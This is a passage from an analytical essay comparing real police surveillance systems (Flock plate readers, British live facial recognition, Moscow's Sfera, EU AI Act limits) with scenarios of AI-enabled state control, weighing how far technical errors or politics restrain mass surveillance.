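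Officers must enter a reason for each search, but Sania and colleagues report that many reasons are too vague for an auditor to check. Some officers have used the data to stalk romantic partners. In August 2026 the city of Surprise, Arizona, put an officer on leave over possible misuse and ended its Flock contract within days, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Surprise cancels Flock contract, asks company to remove all equipment* (2026). In the table's terms, Flock's operators do not reliably obey, but they disobey by doing more with the system than they are allowed to, whereas coup plotters worry about operators who do less than they are told.

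Errors also mattered. Police in Plymouth, Minnesota, stopped the motoring journalist Joel Feder because Flock's cameras had flagged his car as stolen. CBS News' *Plymouth City Council votes to terminate contract with Flock* traces the mistake to another state, where someone had entered a plate incorrectly in a national database, so a better camera would not have prevented it. The council ended the contract, and the police chief unplugged the cameras himself. Feder (2026) writes in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* that a month after the contract ended, the company still would not say when it would remove the hardware.

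Like Plymouth, many other cities and counties have dropped Flock. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports a count by Secure Justice, a campaign group, of 214 since 2021, including 90 in August 2026. Los Angeles let its agreement lapse over civil liberties concerns. Taylor, Texas, said its police used its eight cameras far less than expected and that the cameras had not proved useful in solving crime (FOX 7 Austin's *City of Taylor terminates contract with Flock Safety*).

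The police chief of Kaukauna, Wisconsin, no longer thought plate-reading cameras were worth the money, partly because his department could not work with neighbouring communities on them. A plate reader is valuable largely because it is connected to others, so each city that leaves the network makes it a little less useful to those that stay.

Still, 214 places is under 4 percent of 6,000. Even at August's pace, all of Flock's cities would take about five and a half years to leave. Sania and colleagues, who collected most of their evidence in mid-2025, argued that such a scattered network is hard to dismantle because nobody is in charge of it. The past year suggests that it is also hard to defend, because Flock has to persuade thousands of local councils separately.

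### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police use live facial recognition to look for particular people in a crowd. Cameras on a van or a lamp post scan each passing face, and software compares it with a watchlist. London's watchlist has about 17,000 people. Police compile it mainly from custody photographs because stills from ordinary street cameras are not accurate enough, according to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. The system deletes the face data at once if it finds no match. When it finds one, an officer looks at the alert and decides whether to stop the person.

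The results vary a lot between forces.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | 3,100 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, one year to October 2026 | 406,001 | 26 | 15,600 |
| Suffolk, August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | 20,600 |

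The Hampshire and Suffolk figures come from Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*, which notes that two of the four Suffolk arrests happened during an operation in which the system raised no alerts. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, credits the Croydon trial with a 10.5 percent fall in local crime. This is weak evidence because it only compares one area with its own previous year, and crime may have fallen for other reasons.

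London's Metropolitan Police counted 10 false alerts among the 3 million faces, or one in 300,000. Its later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, gives 12 for "last year". These are the force's own numbers, but even with ten times as many false alerts, the system would be far more accurate than Bostrom's freedom officers could hope to be. Its task is easier, because whether a face matches one of 17,000 photographs has a definite answer, which an officer can check on the spot. Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police replied that the sample was too small to show a significant imbalance.

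The police get few false alerts partly because they scan so few faces. In 2025 they scanned about 3.5 million, in a city of some nine million people. If every Londoner passed 100 such cameras a day, the same error rate would produce 3,000 false alerts daily. The system would also repeatedly flag the same people, those who look like someone on the watchlist. In February 2024 it matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a photograph of his brother. Officers stopped him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. A longer watchlist would produce more false alerts, because each face scanned would be more likely to resemble one on the list.

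The system does almost no interpretation. It checks faces against a list that people drew up earlier. Officers must be within walking distance to intervene, so the Croydon cameras run only when officers are present, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records that on 29 December 2025 its cameras scanned 34,400 faces in the city centre in a little over four hours. They raised 11 alerts, which led to three arrests.

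### What the British courts and ministers decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the London policy in court and lost on 21 April 2026. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court of Justice held that the policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. The policy allows scanning at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The claimants had not argued that scanning so many people was disproportionate, so the judges did not decide whether it was. Page (2026) makes the same point in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* and discusses the significant questions that the narrow challenge left open.

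The following month the police used the technology at a protest for the first time, at an anti-immigration march in central London.

Tight budgets have pushed British police towards facial recognition. The London force is expanding its use while preparing to lose 1,700 officers and staff, and central government has put £11 million into tripling the number of facial recognition vans. Essex, however, paused its use in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, though it later said it was ready to resume. Merseyside has not used the technology because of concerns about some 300,000 mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. By June 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had used it.

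No British statute deals specifically with police facial recognition. On 4 November 2026 the government promised one, along with a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology (Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026)). The same day, the Guardian reported that the Home Office also wanted to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement", which could cover people who had committed no crime. Home Office trials at the Welsh port of Holyhead had recorded 10,264 faces and produced two alerts, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). A clearer law may well lead to more scanning, because forces that now hesitate would know what they are allowed to do.

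### Moscow's metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the ride on social media, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that using facial recognition against him had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, but Russia had left the court's jurisdiction the year before.

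The metro suits this well because millions of people pass through narrow gates one at a time. Sania and colleagues describe its system, Sfera, as part of a project to modernise ticket payments that police turned to other purposes. Sfera can draw on passport records and other government databases. As of 2022, reports linked it to the detention of 141 Moscow residents over protests. Many past protesters said police also picked them up shortly before major holidays, when no protest was under way.

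These reports come largely from the people detained and from journalists, and they could understate or overstate the role of cameras. Some detainees probably never learned how the police found them, while others may blame a camera when an informer was responsible. Either way, the total is small compared with the more than 19,000 detentions that OVD-Info, a Russian human-rights group, counted at anti-war protests across Russia in 2022. Most of those needed no software because the police seized whoever was there.

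Sfera is useful to the government for preventing the next protest. Police already know who attended the last one, so they don't need AI to interpret anyone's intentions, and after a false positive they have to apologize at most. Officers still make every arrest. Russian law does not hinder them, because the 2022 act on biometric data exempts law enforcement. Of the American, British and Russian systems, Moscow's comes closest to satisfying the last three assumptions in the table, using ordinary face matching that predates ChatGPT.

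### The European Union's limits

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from identifying people by face in public in real time. They may still do so to find missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to respond to a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance, and each country must first pass a law allowing the exceptions. The rules don't apply in Britain, which has left the EU. London's routine scanning for anyone on a list of 17,000 would be very hard to fit within them.

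The limits have large gaps. They do not apply to national security, and police face looser rules when they search recorded footage. Hungary's parliament banned Budapest's Pride march in 2025 and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Well over 100,000 people marched anyway. The size of the crowd protected them when the regulation had not, and police later said they would take no action against participants.

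The ban also covers faces and bodies but not phones. Hungary was already a confirmed customer of Webloc, and *Webloc, Penlink's ad-based location surveillance system, and its customers in more countries* (2026) names Austria's interior ministry as another and reports that security agencies in Germany have also acquired it. Data-protection law still applies to these customers, but a government barred from using facial recognition on passers-by can learn much the same thing from their phones' location data.

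### Early, late and undated

Police use of surveillance ran ahead of the year-by-year scenarios. In *AI 2027*, no agency tries to identify the people who protest in Washington in late 2026. By then, real police had arrested metro passengers in Moscow, scanned a march in London and created files on people watching arrests in Maine. Kokotajlo's 2021 story has no police cameras, although Glukhin's arrest came two years earlier. Davidson and colleagues expect the most dangerous uses of AI to need systems better than top human experts. That may be true of seizing power, but harassing opponents has required much less capable systems.

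The use of AI to interpret surveillance data has lagged behind the scenarios. Almost three years after Schneier wrote that mass spying was about to begin, the American, British and Russian systems mostly track faces, phones and number plates, not conversations. Tangles does collect online posts, and secret agencies may have gone much further. The continuous video analysis Ellison described is also mostly absent. The head of London's police plans more AI analysis of street-camera footage, but the Croydon cameras only match faces.

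Most of the other cases have no deadline to compare. Bostrom, Ball and Ellison gave none, and Amodei gave a date for the arrival of powerful AI but not for the surveillance.

### Is politics the only restraint left?

Ball thinks that total surveillance of Americans now depends only on policy and budgets. Epstein (2026), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, takes a similar view in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, writing that automation means the government "is no longer limited by the number of people it employs". He wants state laws to limit it instead. Sania and colleagues add that authoritarian uses of AI do not require very capable models, so concern about them should not wait for better AI.

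The Moscow detentions and the border stop of Carlyn Williams support this view for people the authorities have already singled out. A government can follow a few hundred known activists with a list and some cameras if it faces no legal obstacles. Better technology would reduce the cost, which was already low. Most of the setbacks in the United States were also political or legal, with judges blocking databases and councils voting to cancel contracts.

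Epstein's claim about staff is harder to accept, because ICE would not have needed to hire 12,000 more people if it were no longer limited by its number of employees. Britain's Home Office also plans to increase its immigration-enforcement workforce by 60 percent while it considers facial recognition. Software that finds more people creates more work for the staff who detain them, at least until machines can do that too.

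The difficulty of integrating databases does limit surveillance, but this limit is shrinking and is partly political. ICE could not find every copy of its own Medicaid file, which is a technical failure. But Congress also wanted some American databases kept separate, and once officials ignored that, tens of millions of records moved within months. The US$45.8 million order for a single platform is a small expense for a federal agency. If it were not for errors, I would expect money to solve more of this problem than critics of grand surveillance scenarios assume.

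Joining records spreads any mistakes in them. One license plate entered wrongly in another state got Feder stopped in Minnesota, and unreliable citizenship data threatened to remove legitimate voters from the rolls. Cheaper AI does not correct a false record, and may make it look more convincing by attaching a confidence score. How much these errors matter again depends on politics. Plymouth's council gave up its cameras after one prominent mistake, while Xinjiang's authorities detained thousands of people on flimsy grounds. But political decisions do not remove the errors, and a government that wants to stop every plotter, as the one in Bostrom's scenario would, needs accuracy that none of these systems has shown for anything except matching a face to a photograph.

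ICE's backlog of unscreened citizenship records offers a practical test of the two views. If the new platform can clear a backlog like that in days and produce sound leads, the case for technical limits will be much weaker. If it clears the backlog but sends agents to thousands of wrong addresses, the technical limit will remain, and the courts will determine whether anyone has to respect it.
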